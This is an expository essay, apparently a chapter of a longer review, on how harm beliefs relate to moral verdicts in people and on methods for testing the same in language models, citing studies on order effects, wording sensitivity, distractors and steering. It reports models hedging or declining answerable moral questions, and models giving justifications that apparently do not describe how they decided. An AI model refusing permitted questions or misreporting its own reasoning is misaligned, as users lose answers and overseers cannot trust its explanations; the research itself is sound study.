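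The sleeping pill result is harder to explain this way, because participants changed their moral ratings after reading one paragraph about traffic deaths, without years of hearing people call the pills wrong. McHugh and colleagues could answer that everyone has already learned to classify causing deaths as wrong, and that the paragraph led participants to see the pills as a case of it. That is plausible, but it means that a harm belief did produce the verdict in this case. The theory has to predict when harm will matter and when habit will be enough, or it only explains results after the fact.

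That is difficult because, as McHugh and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can know everything a person has learned. But they do make some testable predictions. For example, if two acts are equally severe, people should consider the one they have more consistently heard called wrong a more typical example of wrongdoing.

### Harm that people do not condemn

Royzman and Borislow's cases of harm that people accept, such as a boxer hitting his opponent to win, challenge the idea that harm leads to condemnation at all. McHugh and colleagues found something similar when they asked 613 people about two people doing something that could harm either of them. Only half said it was wrong. If people accept so much harm, perhaps in other cases they condemn something that often comes with it, such as unfairness or a broken promise.

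But a cause does not have to be sufficient. Striking a match causes the flame, even though the match would not light without oxygen. Harm may likewise affect verdicts only when the victim has not agreed to it or the person causing it has cheated. Most of these cases also lack the vulnerable victim that Schein and Gray require. A boxer, for example, has trained for the fight and can hit back.

To settle this, a researcher would need to vary harm and unfairness separately, as the research on health did with harm and disgust. Kürthy and Sousa varied only the fairness of the fight. A new study could also vary the injury, giving the loser a bruise in some fights and a broken jaw in others. If the worse injury made people condemn the winner more when he cheated but not when he fought fairly, then harm would matter to the verdict, but only when people see an injustice.

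### Changing the belief on its own

A better experiment on the Julie and Mark case would first ask people how likely they think the siblings are to suffer, how disgusted they feel, and how wrong the act was. Half would then read believable evidence that siblings in this position almost never come to harm, and that Julie and Mark knew this beforehand. If the pair hadn't known, people could still condemn them for taking a risk, even if it ended well. The other half would read an equally long and reassuring text about another subject. Everyone would then answer the same questions again.

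Some people will not believe the evidence, so their verdicts don't show what happens when a harm belief changes. The researcher should still include them when comparing the two groups, because the people who are easiest to persuade may differ from the rest in other ways. If harm beliefs fall and verdicts soften while disgust stays the same, the verdict depends at least partly on the harm belief. If disgust falls too, the result is ambiguous, because the evidence may have softened the verdict by making the act seem less repulsive. If harm beliefs fall a lot and verdicts don't change, most people were condemning the act for some other reason.

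To test the opposite direction, other participants could read an argument that incest is wrong, or is not wrong, whatever its consequences. If they then changed their minds about how likely the siblings were to suffer, their moral views would be affecting their harm beliefs, as in the research on capital punishment. The same people might show both effects, and researchers could then estimate how strong each one is.

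## Putting the two questions to a language model

A person can hear the story of Julie and Mark for the first time only once, but a researcher can put it to a language model in a thousand separate conversations. Unless the model has a memory feature, no answer can affect the next. Royzman and colleagues waited four weeks between the verdict and the credulity check to keep one from influencing the other. With a model, a researcher can avoid the wait by asking each question in a new conversation.

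Other problems are worse with a language model than with people. The model's training text probably contains the best-known stories along with people's verdicts on them, small changes of wording can reverse its answers, and it may refuse to answer. A two-part test for a model therefore needs extra steps.

| Step | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. Use new stories as well as familiar ones | Verdicts that the model repeats from its training text |
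| 2. Ask about harm and wrongness in separate conversations | One answer influencing the other |
| 3. Also ask both together, in both orders | Not knowing how strong that influence is |
| 4. Repeat each question many times | Taking a chance answer for the usual one |
| 5. Vary the wording and reverse the scale | Taking a reaction to the format for a moral view |
| 6. Record refusals and hedged answers | Averages that cover only the easy cases |
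| 7. Ask whether the claim of no harm is believable | Calling an act harmless when the model rates it as harmful |
| 8. Ask about the no-harm-no-foul standard | Seeing a contradiction where there is none |

### Familiar stories and new ones

People have discussed Julie and Mark in articles, lectures and web pages since 2001. A model trained on this material could learn the usual verdict on the story, and even the psychologists' conclusion that people condemn the siblings without a reason. If McHugh and colleagues are right that people mostly call such acts wrong and then change the subject, the training text will also contain far more verdicts than arguments.

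Changing the siblings' names won't help much, because the plot is so distinctive, so the researcher needs new acts. For example, a potter's wife asks him in her will to mix her ashes into a glaze. After her death he glazes a set of bowls with it, eats his breakfast from one every morning and tells nobody. Many people would find this disturbing, but it is hard to say who suffers. To check whether a story was in a model's training text, the researcher can give the model the opening lines and ask it to continue. Correct details indicate that the story was there, but a failure to supply them doesn't rule this out, because training text can influence a model that cannot recite it.

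The set should also include acts that people find about equally wrong but that differ in harm. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses one-sentence descriptions that people had already rated for wrongness on a five-point scale. A teenage boy chuckling at an amputee on the subway and a drunk elderly man offering oral sex to anyone in a bar both received an average rating of 3.4, though only the boy's act has an obvious victim. If a model rates the boy's act as much more harmful but no more wrong, it is at least not giving the same number to both questions.

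### Asking separately and together

Suppose a model rates the potter's breakfasts from 0 to 100, and its average ratings are as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| How the researcher asks | Harm | Wrongness |
|---|---|---|
| In separate conversations | 8 | 62 |
| Together, harm first | 8 | 35 |
| Together, wrongness first | 24 | 62 |

When the model gets the two questions in separate conversations, it rates the act as almost harmless but fairly wrong. When the harm question comes first in the same conversation, the wrongness rating drops by 27 points, although the story and the wrongness question are the same.

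The drop may occur because the model matches its verdict to the harm rating it has already given. A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers. In most writing, someone who has just called an act harmless goes on to excuse it, so after an 8 for harm, a low number for wrongness is a more likely continuation than 62. Training may strengthen this tendency if the people who compare a model's answers prefer consistent answers. The drop could then occur even if harm played no part in the verdict the model gives when asked only about wrongness.

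But there are other possible explanations. The model might lower its wrongness rating just because it has given a low number for harm. To test this, the researcher could first ask an unrelated question with a low number as its answer, such as how expensive the bowls were to make, and see whether the wrongness rating still falls. The harm question might also lead the model to consider facts in the potter's favour, such as his wife's request. In that case, asking the model to describe how each person was affected, without rating the harm, should lower the wrongness rating too.

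In the bottom row, the wrongness rating influences the harm rating instead of the reverse. After rating the act 62 for wrongness, the model rates the harm at 24 rather than 8, much as a person might look for a victim after condemning an act.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studied how models' earlier answers shape their later ones. Its results suggest that these order effects can arise inside the model, and that they vary between models, between releases and with the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. A researcher therefore can't measure the effect in one model and assume it will be the same in another.

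A user who only asks whether the potter did wrong will get answers like 62, and a user who has just discussed the harm will get answers like 35, so neither number alone is the model's true verdict. For a two-part test, the separate answers are the better starting point, because the model can't adjust either to fit the other. Even so, many models write out reasoning before they answer, and they may bring up harm there unprompted. If the developer makes this reasoning visible, the researcher should keep it and note how often harm comes up.

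Using separate conversations also limits the analysis. Haidt, Koller and Dias could check whether each participant's answer about harm matched the same participant's verdict. A model's individual harm and wrongness ratings come from unrelated conversations, so there is no meaningful way to pair them. The researcher can only compare averages across stories, which requires stories that differ in harm.

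### How often to ask, and when

Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) asked two models to rate the wrongness of ten kinds of act from 0 to 100, with one act per conversation and 30 repeats of every condition. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) collected 100 answers to each version of its yes-or-no questions, which keeps the margin of error within about 10 percentage points. A two-part test with ten stories, four wordings, four ways of asking (harm alone, wrongness alone, and both together in either order) and 30 repeats would take 4,800 conversations.

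Asking a model about the same story more times gives a more precise estimate of how it answers that story. The repeated answers can't be treated as a sample of people, because, as Himmelreich points out, answers from a single model are not statistically independent. Repeats also don't increase the number of stories sampled, so a study with five stories still has a sample of five even if the model answers each one a thousand times.

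The timing of the questions matters too. Himmelreich asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the same question about a runaway trolley in two rounds, nine days apart, in March 2026. The share of "yes" answers fell from 30 to 14 per cent, although OpenAI's label for the model version had not changed. A researcher who asked about harm one week and about wrongness the next could mistake a change like this for a difference between the two questions. Fourie and colleagues avoided the problem by going through every condition once before repeating any.

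They also found that what the user says earlier in a conversation affects the model's ratings. Before asking for a rating, they had the user talk about work in one of twenty professions, without expressing any moral opinion. GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law differed by 36 points between the professions with the most lenient and the harshest ratings, and with some professions the model rated breaking the law as more wrong than killing. The researchers looked for a neutral introduction, but even a generic one led the models to assume that the user had some profession, so it is safest to include only the story and the question.

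In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) asked six models how wrong the act was in each of 90 one-sentence stories. To measure how steady the verdicts were, they repeated the full set five times, in a different order each time. Agreement between the five rounds ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4, where 1 is perfect agreement. In five of the six models, agreement was highest for stories about degrading or impure acts, which are the closest to harmless-taboo stories. A model can therefore give a very steady verdict on a taboo, but we would expect this steadiness whether the model had assessed the harm or only learned that people condemn such acts. Oliver and colleagues also told the models that their answers should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning, which may have made the answers look steadier.

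### Small changes of wording

Himmelreich's question was about the version of the trolley problem in which pulling a lever saves five people but kills one. When the user asked "Should I pull the lever?" and referred to the problem only by name, GPT-4o answered yes 14 per cent of the time. When the user asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, it answered yes 99 per cent of the time. When the user kept the "Should I" wording but described the situation in full, it answered yes 100 per cent of the time. So answers to the original question revealed little about whether GPT-4o would approve of pulling the lever.

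Yes-or-no questions carry a further risk. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* reports that most of the models it tested, though not GPT-4o, tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so the phrasing of the question affected the decision. People did not have this tendency. If a model answered "no" to everything, its answers would imply that an act harmed no one and that it was not OK. A researcher would conclude that the model condemns harmless acts, although it had assessed neither harm nor wrongness. Asking "Was it wrong?" in half the conversations exposes the problem, because a "no" to that question means the act was not wrong. This wording also avoids "OK", which may lead the model to report what people accept instead of giving a verdict.

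Even the labels on the answers can change a model's choices. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an experiment by Takemoto in which models chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto had reported that most models share people's preference for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer. With Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, Oh and Demberg got almost the same results as he did. But when they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model chose (B) in nearly all its valid answers, and almost all its apparent preferences reversed.

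These preferences had come from an accident in how Takemoto's program generated the dilemmas. For example, the option that spared the old was Case 1 about three times as often as Case 2, so a model that favoured Case 1 for any reason would seem to favour the old. Oh and Demberg corrected this, then gave four models 16 versions of each dilemma that differed only in details such as labels, order and punctuation. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer to all 16 versions for about 13 per cent of the dilemmas, and the other three did so for less than 2 per cent.

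Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. This is convincing for the small models but less so for the largest. Each rewording changed between 11 and 52 per cent of the largest model's answers. If those changes had been spread randomly across the dilemmas, only 2 or 3 per cent of the dilemmas would have kept the same answer throughout, so the model must have been fairly consistent on some and very inconsistent on others. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* breaks the results down by the kind of choice. Llama 3.1 70B's answers changed 16 per cent of the time when the choice was between humans and pets, but 70 per cent when it was between men and women. A model with no preference between men and women still has to choose, and an option's label may be enough to decide it. The models were also highly accurate when one option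 spared everybody.

Newer models generally give more consistent answers, though not all do. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested each model on each question 33 times, 12 of them with the answer options in reverse order. For 83 per cent of model-question pairs, all 33 answers were the same. But the order of the options shifted GPT-5 mini's yes-or-no answers by up to 23 percentage points.

Numerical scales have the same problem. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) gave models a moral questionnaire with a six-point scale, once with 1 as the lowest rating and once with 1 as the highest. The scores could differ, and the researchers had no way to tell which was closer to the model's actual view, so they averaged the two. Averaging cancels a preference for high or low numbers, but if the two scores are far apart, a study should report both.

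The story's wording needs to vary too. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for adding a sentence in which a dilemma's narrator claims to have done nothing wrong, without changing the events. Harmless-taboo stories tend to have a cheerful tone, and a similar edit would show whether the tone alone softens the verdict.

### Refusals and hedges

When Himmelreich asked GPT-4o whether to pull the lever, it gave no clear answer 69 per cent of the time, answered yes 14 per cent of the time and answered no 17 per cent of the time. Without the unclear answers, the share of "yes" would have been 45 per cent, still far below the 99 per cent he got when he asked whether pulling it was permissible. He argues that GPT-4o was reacting to a request for advice, and that researchers should not read its refusals as a moral stance.

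Fourie and colleagues had only 102 such replies in 12,000 conversations, and most concerned acts that people disagree about, such as breaking the law. Some of the hedged replies contained a usable rating, and these ratings were lower than the ones the models gave without hedging, so dropping them would have made the models seem harsher than they were. There are probably more refusals for harmless-taboo stories, since a developer's safeguards may react to any mention of incest or cannibalism. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, could not use two of their four models, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, because they did not produce valid results.

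Forcing a model to answer can change its answers. Oh and Demberg tried to prevent replies such as "I cannot choose" by telling the models never to begin with "I". This instruction changed 87 per cent of Llama 2 7B's valid answers. It is better to let the model refuse, and to report how many answers about harm and how many about wrongness were plain, hedged or missing. If a model rates the harm of ten acts but the wrongness of only six, the two averages describe different sets of acts.

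### Belief and the standard

A credulity check works differently for a model. If asked whether the potter's breakfasts hurt anyone, the model may repeat what the story states, because developers train models to answer questions from a given text. The researcher should therefore also ask about real life, such as how likely it is that a real widower who did this would come to regret it. If the model rates harm at 8 within the story but puts the chance of regret in real life at 60 per cent, the low harm rating may only show that it can follow a story.

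The researcher should also ask whether the model accepts the no-harm-no-foul standard, using the two statements that Royzman and colleagues gave their students. Only a model that accepts the standard would contradict itself by rating an act as both harmless and wrong. As with people, accepting the standard doesn't prove that the model applies it. The researcher should ask about the standard and the act in separate conversations, because a model that has just chosen a principle may adjust its next verdict to match.

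### Three models and a dead dog

A preprint, *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, put harmless-taboo scenarios to three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1-Preview and GPT-5. In its first study, the models' judgements were similar to people's, but the models condemned the acts slightly less and were slightly less inclined to prevent them. How much an act "bothered" a model predicted how wrong the model judged it, but how much harm the model perceived did not. The researchers conclude that models can learn the structure of people's moral intuitions from text alone, without having emotions.

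Whether a model is more lenient than people depends on which people it is compared with. In the 1993 interviews, poorer adults in Recife condemned the offensive acts far more often than Philadelphia students did. A model can also be similar to people overall and still differ greatly from them in particular cases. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two OpenAI models with 940 people, who rated 60 situations. The models' predictions correlated highly with people's ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations.

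Range restriction could easily explain why perceived harm did not predict the verdicts, since a model that follows the text will rate nearly all of these scenarios low in harm. The text does not restrict the ratings for being bothered in the same way. To rule this out, a researcher would check how much the harm ratings varied, then add acts that differ more in harm. An analysis that includes both ratings could also miss an effect of harm. If a model rates an act as bothersome partly because someone might suffer, the analysis can attribute the effect of harm to being bothered.

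The models may also have learned the result from the psychology literature. Haidt, Koller and Dias used the story about the dog in their 1993 comparison of harm and being bothered, and others have summarised that comparison many times since. Testing the models on new stories would make it less likely that they were reproducing a published pattern.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asks models about both harm and wrongness across a wider range of acts, using short scenarios that involve harm, unfairness or impurity. For each scenario, models respond to five separate statements about wrongness, punishment, harm, negative consequences and whether they would do the same. The researchers present each statement twice, once with the options running from "agree" to "disagree" and once in reverse. They then average the responses on wrongness and punishment into one score, and those on harm and consequences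 into another.

In these scenarios, the models' ratings of harm and condemnation were linked. The researchers also used *steering*, which means changing a model's internal activity along a chosen direction while it answers, to make the models respond as if disgusted. This raised condemnation overall, but the link mostly remained. The link fits the idea that harm failed to predict verdicts in the preprint because its scenarios varied too little in harm, although the two projects also differ in other ways. It is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that the models' verdicts depend on their harm ratings. Since the measure of condemnation includes punishment, some of the link may reflect judgments about what should happen to the offender rather than whether the act was wrong.

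### What "bothered" can mean for a model

When a person says it would bother her to watch a family eat their dog, she is predicting her own reaction. A model's answer to the same question could be a prediction of how most people would react, or an imitation of how a person would answer. Neither requires the model to have feelings. If the model is predicting people's reactions, the preprint's result means that the model's verdicts follow its predictions of what would upset people, which is not evidence of intuition.

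Models' reports about their own states may also have little to do with how they then act. A release from Harvard's Ash Center describes research by Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu in which four leading models reported feeling conflicted about ethical dilemmas and then made sweeping, decisive choices.

The simplest possibility is that "bothered" and "wrong" are two words for the same disapproval. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that some models mix kinds of good and bad that people keep separate. For one set of sentences, people's moral ratings had almost no correlation with objective economic values (0.05). When models rated the same sentences, their moral and economic ratings correlated at 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B. Several open-weight models also gave worse moral ratings to sentences with worse grammar. If a model can't separate morality from economic value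 or grammar, its ratings of being bothered will probably predict its moral verdicts, whatever produces those verdicts. A researcher could check this by also asking the model how ugly or badly described each act is. If those ratings predict wrongness just as accurately as ratings of being bothered do, the result isn't specific to emotion.

This makes the missing effect of harm more puzzling, since a general sense of good and bad should affect harm ratings too. One explanation is that the stories state that nobody was hurt but not whether the act would bother an observer, so general disapproval can affect only the answer about the observer.

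### Condemning an act and helping with it

The second study in *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested GPT-5 in an agentic mode, in which the model carries out tasks as well as answering questions. GPT-5 consistently condemned the questionable acts but often complied with direct requests for help with them. It always refused in a control scenario where the user stated malicious intent. The preprint treats the gap between verdict and action as a serious limitation, especially for wrongs that don't involve harm.

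Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* distinguishes recognising the reasons for an action from being disposed to act on them, and notes that either can occur without the other. GPT-5's behaviour could be an example of this, but it could also reflect a defensible view. Some people in the 1993 interviews likewise condemned an offensive act but didn't want anyone to interfere. A librarian may think it wrong to eat a pet and still help a reader find a recipe. On that view, a model can reasonably say what it thinks is wrong with a harmless act and then leave the decision to the user.

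Perceived harm might therefore matter more to what GPT-5 helps with than to what it condemns. The control scenario can't establish this, because its user also announces a bad intention, and developers train models to refuse such requests. A better comparison would include a request that would clearly hurt someone but comes from a user with no ill will, such as a plan to serve the dog to guests who are allergic to something in the marinade. If GPT-5 refused that too, or at least warned the user, it would be responding to harm. If it simply helped, it probably refused the control request because of the stated malice.

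## Testing whether a model's verdict depends on its harm assessment

In the invented example of the potter's breakfasts, the model separately rated harm at 8 out of 100 and wrongness at 62. These numbers don't show whether the verdict depends on the harm rating. If the model had thought the bowls were dangerous, it might have rated wrongness at 85, or still at 62.

To show that the verdict depends on the harm assessment, a researcher needs four results, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

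| What to show | How to check it | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm rating is stable | Repeat the question and vary the wording | The model recites a learned answer |
| The verdict varies with the harm rating | Compare acts that differ in harm | The acts also differ in other ways |
| The verdict changes when only the information about harm changes | Change one fact in a fixed story | The new words affect both answers separately |
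| The verdict changes because the harm assessment does | Change the assessment and leave the story alone | The intervention also changed something else |

A researcher can compare a model's verdict with its harm rating only if the rating is stable. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) gives some reason to hope that it will be. Its researchers asked eight models to identify the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then made changes that should not matter morally. The models often listed more or fewer features after a change, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. The researchers warn that such a test is better at detecting failure than at confirming success, since a model that had memorised its answers would pass easily.

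In *Sparks of Rationality*, condemnation correlated with harm ratings, but the scenarios differed in many ways besides harm.

### Two answers learned separately

A student who has memorised the capital and currency of every European country will say "Paris" and "the euro" for France, and "Warsaw" and "the złoty" for Poland. Her answers go together, but she doesn't work out the currency from the capital. If someone convinces her that France has moved its capital to Lyon, she will still say that its currency is the euro.

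A language model may have learned both its harm ratings and its moral verdicts by reproducing people's answers. People call punching a stranger both harmful and wrong. They also call incest wrong, even in the story of the siblings Julie and Mark, which states that nobody was hurt. A model that reproduces these answers will give harm ratings that correlate with its verdicts, because people's answers correlate, and it will condemn the siblings while rating the harm as low. Changing its harm assessment would then leave its verdict unchanged.

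This objection does not depend on the model having learned from people, since children do too. Suppose a model learned from human writing that harmful acts are usually wrong, judged an unfamiliar act harmful, and condemned it for that reason. Its verdict would depend on its harm assessment, even though it learned the general rule from people.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare moral judgement with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer sums would repeat their mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes numbers smaller, and its predictions would not show that it could do arithmetic. In ethics, researchers similarly struggle to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data (*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, 2026). Haas and colleagues call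 this the *facsimile problem*.

An early example is Delphi, a system trained on people's moral judgements. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports a test of Delphi on the five offensive stories from the 1993 interviews. Delphi's earlier answers had led the researchers to expect that, like people whose ethics centre on harm and autonomy, it would be unlikely to condemn these acts, but it called all five wrong. We can't tell from its verdicts alone whether it had learned one set of answers to general moral questions and another to stories about eating dogs, or had assessed the acts as harmful.

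*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes challenging each step of a model's argument, on the theory that an imitation of reasoning should fail under questioning. Research on dumbfounding gives reason for caution, because when Royzman and colleagues challenged students about Julie and Mark, the students withdrew reasons they still believed. A model may likewise give way under questioning even though it had a reason, or hold out because it has learned what people usually say in reply.

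### Four acts and two slopes

An example with invented numbers shows what ratings of different acts can and can't establish. Suppose a model rates two ordinary acts and two taboo acts, with harm and wrongness rated in separate conversations.

| Act | Harm | Wrongness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and harmless: going for a walk | 5 | 5 |
| Ordinary and harmful: punching a stranger | 80 | 75 |
| Taboo and harmless: eating one's own dead dog | 10 | 60 |
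| Taboo and harmful: killing a neighbour's dog and eating it | 85 | 90 |

Between the two ordinary acts, the model's harm rating rises by 75 points and its wrongness rating by 70, or 0.93 points of wrongness per point of harm. Between the two taboo acts, harm also rises by 75 points, but wrongness rises by only 30, or 0.40 points per point of harm. The two harmless acts have nearly equal harm ratings, yet the model rates the taboo one 55 points higher for wrongness.

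The 55-point difference in wrongness is the clearest evidence that something besides rated harm affects the verdict. The model rates the dead dog case 5 points more harmful than the walk, but at 0.93 points of wrongness per point of harm, that would explain only about 5 of the 55 points. The other 50 could come from a learned habit of condemning taboo acts or from a principle such as respect for the dead animal. Neither is necessarily a mistake, since the model may reject the no-harm-no-foul standard.

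We would expect a figure like 0.93 if the model's verdicts on ordinary acts depended on harm, but also if the model had learned separately that people call punching harmful and that they call it wrong. A punch also differs from a walk in ways other than harm. For example, it is illegal, and the person being hit did not consent.

The 0.40 may reflect the upper limit of the wrongness scale, which stops at 100, rather than harm mattering less than half as much to the model once a taboo is involved. The taboo act starts at 60, so if harm added the same 70 points that it adds to the ordinary act, the rating would have to be 130. As a share of the room left on the scale, harm has almost the same effect on both acts, raising the ordinary act by 70 of the 95 points available (74 per cent) and the taboo act by 30 of 40 (75 per cent). To test whether the taboo weakens the effect of harm, a researcher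 could use milder taboos, whose ratings start lower, or ask the model which of two acts is worse.

A single correlation would not show most of this. Harm and wrongness correlate at 0.81 across the four acts, so a researcher who reported only that number might conclude that the model's verdicts were mostly about harm. A set of only harmless taboo acts, as in the preprint about the dead dog, would instead make the effect of harm hard to detect, because harm would vary too little across the acts (range restriction).

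### One story and one changed fact

Killing a neighbour's dog is more harmful than eating one's own, but it also destroys someone else's property and betrays a neighbour. To isolate the harm, the researcher should keep the story fixed and change only a reported finding about the act's effects.

The researcher writes four new versions of the potter's story. In each, the potter reads a laboratory report about kiln fumes before firing the bowls with his wife's ashes. Only the report's findings differ between versions.

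| Finding | If the verdict depends on harm | If the verdict follows alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| Fumes from his type of kiln do not affect the neighbours | Starting point | Starting point |
| Fumes from his type of kiln damage the neighbours' lungs | Harsher | Harsher |
| Fumes from a type of kiln he does not own damage the neighbours' lungs | Little change | Harsher |
| People living near his type of kiln need twice as many inhalers | Harsher | Little change |

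The potter has to read the report before he fires the bowls because the verdict may depend on what he knew at the time, as with Julie and Mark. The model may condemn him for ignoring the danger to his neighbours, but that verdict also depends on there being a danger.

The researcher should then run the same four versions with an ordinary glaze in place of the ashes. The taboo stories and the ordinary ones would differ only in whether the ashes are used, so the researcher could compare the effect of harm with and without the taboo without having to compare stories about punches with stories about dogs.

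The philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and universities give similar advice in a roadmap for testing moral competence (described in UAB Reporter, 2026). They recommend varying both morally relevant and irrelevant details in each question. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, so a model's verdict should take the party into account. It should not depend on whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

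*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tests 14 models and controls the wording more strictly. The two sentences in each "moral" pair differ in harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property or loyalty. Comparison pairs involve norms or plain descriptions, and the norm pairs use the same four sentence templates as the moral pairs, in similar proportions. Both sentences in each pair have the same number of tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text), so a model can't use length to tell them apart. The researchers also chose the pairs for rating without looking at any model's output. A study of harm could use the same method but would need a separate set of pairs in which only harm changes.

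Models respond to some changes in how a harm comes about. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, models from 2023, on several versions of each of ten scenarios. Like people, the models rated an act as less permissible when the harm was avoidable and was a means to the goal instead of a side effect. The harm was mild in all the scenarios, so its severity can't explain the difference. But the researchers asked about permissibility and intention, not about how much harm the models saw, so the experiment doesn't show whether the verdicts depended on a harm assessment.

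Asking for a harm rating in every version also guards against wrongly concluding that a model's verdict doesn't depend on its harm assessment. Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new scenarios that mixed morally important details with irrelevant ones, and several of the six models they tested were significantly worse than people at picking out the important ones. If a model overlooks the neighbours' inhalers, its verdict will stay the same even if that verdict depends on perceived harm. An unchanged verdict is therefore evidence against dependence only if the harm rating went up.

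Even if the model's verdict on the potter changes as it should, the model may have learned its answers about harm and wrongness separately, because people who write about fumes that damage lungs call them harmful and also call releasing them wrong. A better test would use a harm that the model has to work out because nobody has written about it. Suppose that on the potter's island, ash glazes turn the smoke blue, bees stay in their hives when they see blue smoke, and the islanders live on fruit that only those bees pollinate. No sentence says that anyone will suffer, and the training text contains no verdicts on blue smoke. If the model now rates firing the bowls as more harmful and more wrong, it has probably worked out that people will go hungry, and a memorised verdict can't explain the change.

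The model could still reach its verdict without using its harm assessment. For example, it might recognise the general outline of a story in which a selfish man ruins his village, and condemn him as people condemn such characters. To rule this out, the researcher would have to change the assessment without changing any words in the story, for instance by steering the model's internal activity.

### Verdicts that change when the act does not

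If a verdict changes while the act stays the same, something other than the act's harm may be affecting it. Two 2026 studies found such changes in models' verdicts, but neither asked the models about harm.

Fourie and colleagues varied the user's profession. GPT-4.1 mini's ratings for depriving someone of pleasure differed by up to 36.8 points between professions, slightly more than its ratings for breaking the law. The other model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had its largest difference, 21.7 points, for breaking the law. Its ratings for killing hardly moved from their average of 99.5, but they had almost no room to rise.

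The changes were systematic. GPT-4.1 mini rated cheating most harshly when the user was a casino pit boss, and it was much more lenient about breaking the law when the user was a community organiser than when the user was a repossession agent. Fourie and colleagues conclude that the user's role influences the models' moral judgments.

That describes the ratings correctly, but harm could still explain part of the pattern. The models rated bare phrases such as "breaking the law", which covers everything from a peaceful sit-in to a burglary. A model may have taken the phrase to mean a protest after a conversation with a community organiser, but breaking into a garage to seize a car after one with a repossession agent. It would then have assessed the harm of two different acts, and its verdicts could have followed that harm closely. A researcher could test this by describing one particular offence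 in full and asking for harm and wrongness ratings under every role.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added irrelevant material to moral questions. They collected 60 "distractors", half of them short texts and half images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. An unpleasant text might describe a foul smell, and a pleasant one might describe a picnic. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small models with three or four billion parameters each.

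In one test, models had to choose between two actions, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run or ignoring them. When one option was clearly better, unpleasant texts reduced the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose it by more than 30 percentage points on average. But every kind of text, including the pleasant ones, lowered that probability. Compared with neutral texts, the biggest average drop in any of the four models was a little over 10 points. Much of the 30-point drop therefore came from adding any text at all, which may just have confused a small model.

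In another test, which is closer to asking for a verdict, Shaw and colleagues gave the models 500 questions of the form "Is this action wrong?" For Qwen3 4B, unpleasant texts raised the probability of the answer "It's wrong" by over 20 points compared with no text, and by over 15 points compared with neutral text. For GPT-4.1, the difference was not significant. Landy and Goodwin's corrected estimate of the effect of unrelated disgust on people's verdicts was about zero, so Qwen3 4B may have a weakness that people don't share.

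The questions described the same actions each time, so a model had less room to imagine a different act than in the research on user roles. The unpleasant text could still have made the model rate the action as more harmful. If the harm and wrongness ratings both rose, the researcher could not tell whether the model's harm assessment produced the harsher verdict or the text affected both ratings separately. If only the wrongness rating rose, the text must have affected the verdict other than through the harm assessment. Even then, harm could still matter, because a verdict can depend both on harm and on something else, such as a bad smell.

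Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made two small models more sensitive to it. In cases with a clearly better option, letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. Shaw and colleagues read Qwen3's reasoning and found passages about how a user who had just dealt with a messy roommate might be in a bad mood and act accordingly. The model seems to have been predicting what a person would do, although it was asked what to do.

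### The model's own reasons

Qwen3's remark about the roommate suggests that a researcher might learn what produced a verdict by reading the model's reasoning. If the model writes that the potter did little wrong because nobody was hurt, this looks like direct evidence that harm mattered to the verdict. The strength of that evidence depends partly on whether the model gave the reason before or after the verdict.

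In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. They told models either to reason and then decide or to decide and then explain, and compared the reasons given in each order. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds, half about outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, and half about duties and fairness, such as protecting the vulnerable.

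| | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reasons about outcomes | 53% | 62% |
| Preference for saving the larger group (0 = never, 1 = always) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

*The shares are calculated from the published averages.*

When the models decided before explaining, they saved the larger group less often but appealed to outcomes more. These findings can be consistent, because a reason about outcomes can also favour saving one young doctor over two elderly criminals. Still, they suggest that the explanations were not simply descriptions of how the models had decided. Samway and colleagues suspect that models which decide first rely on associations from training and then construct a justification.

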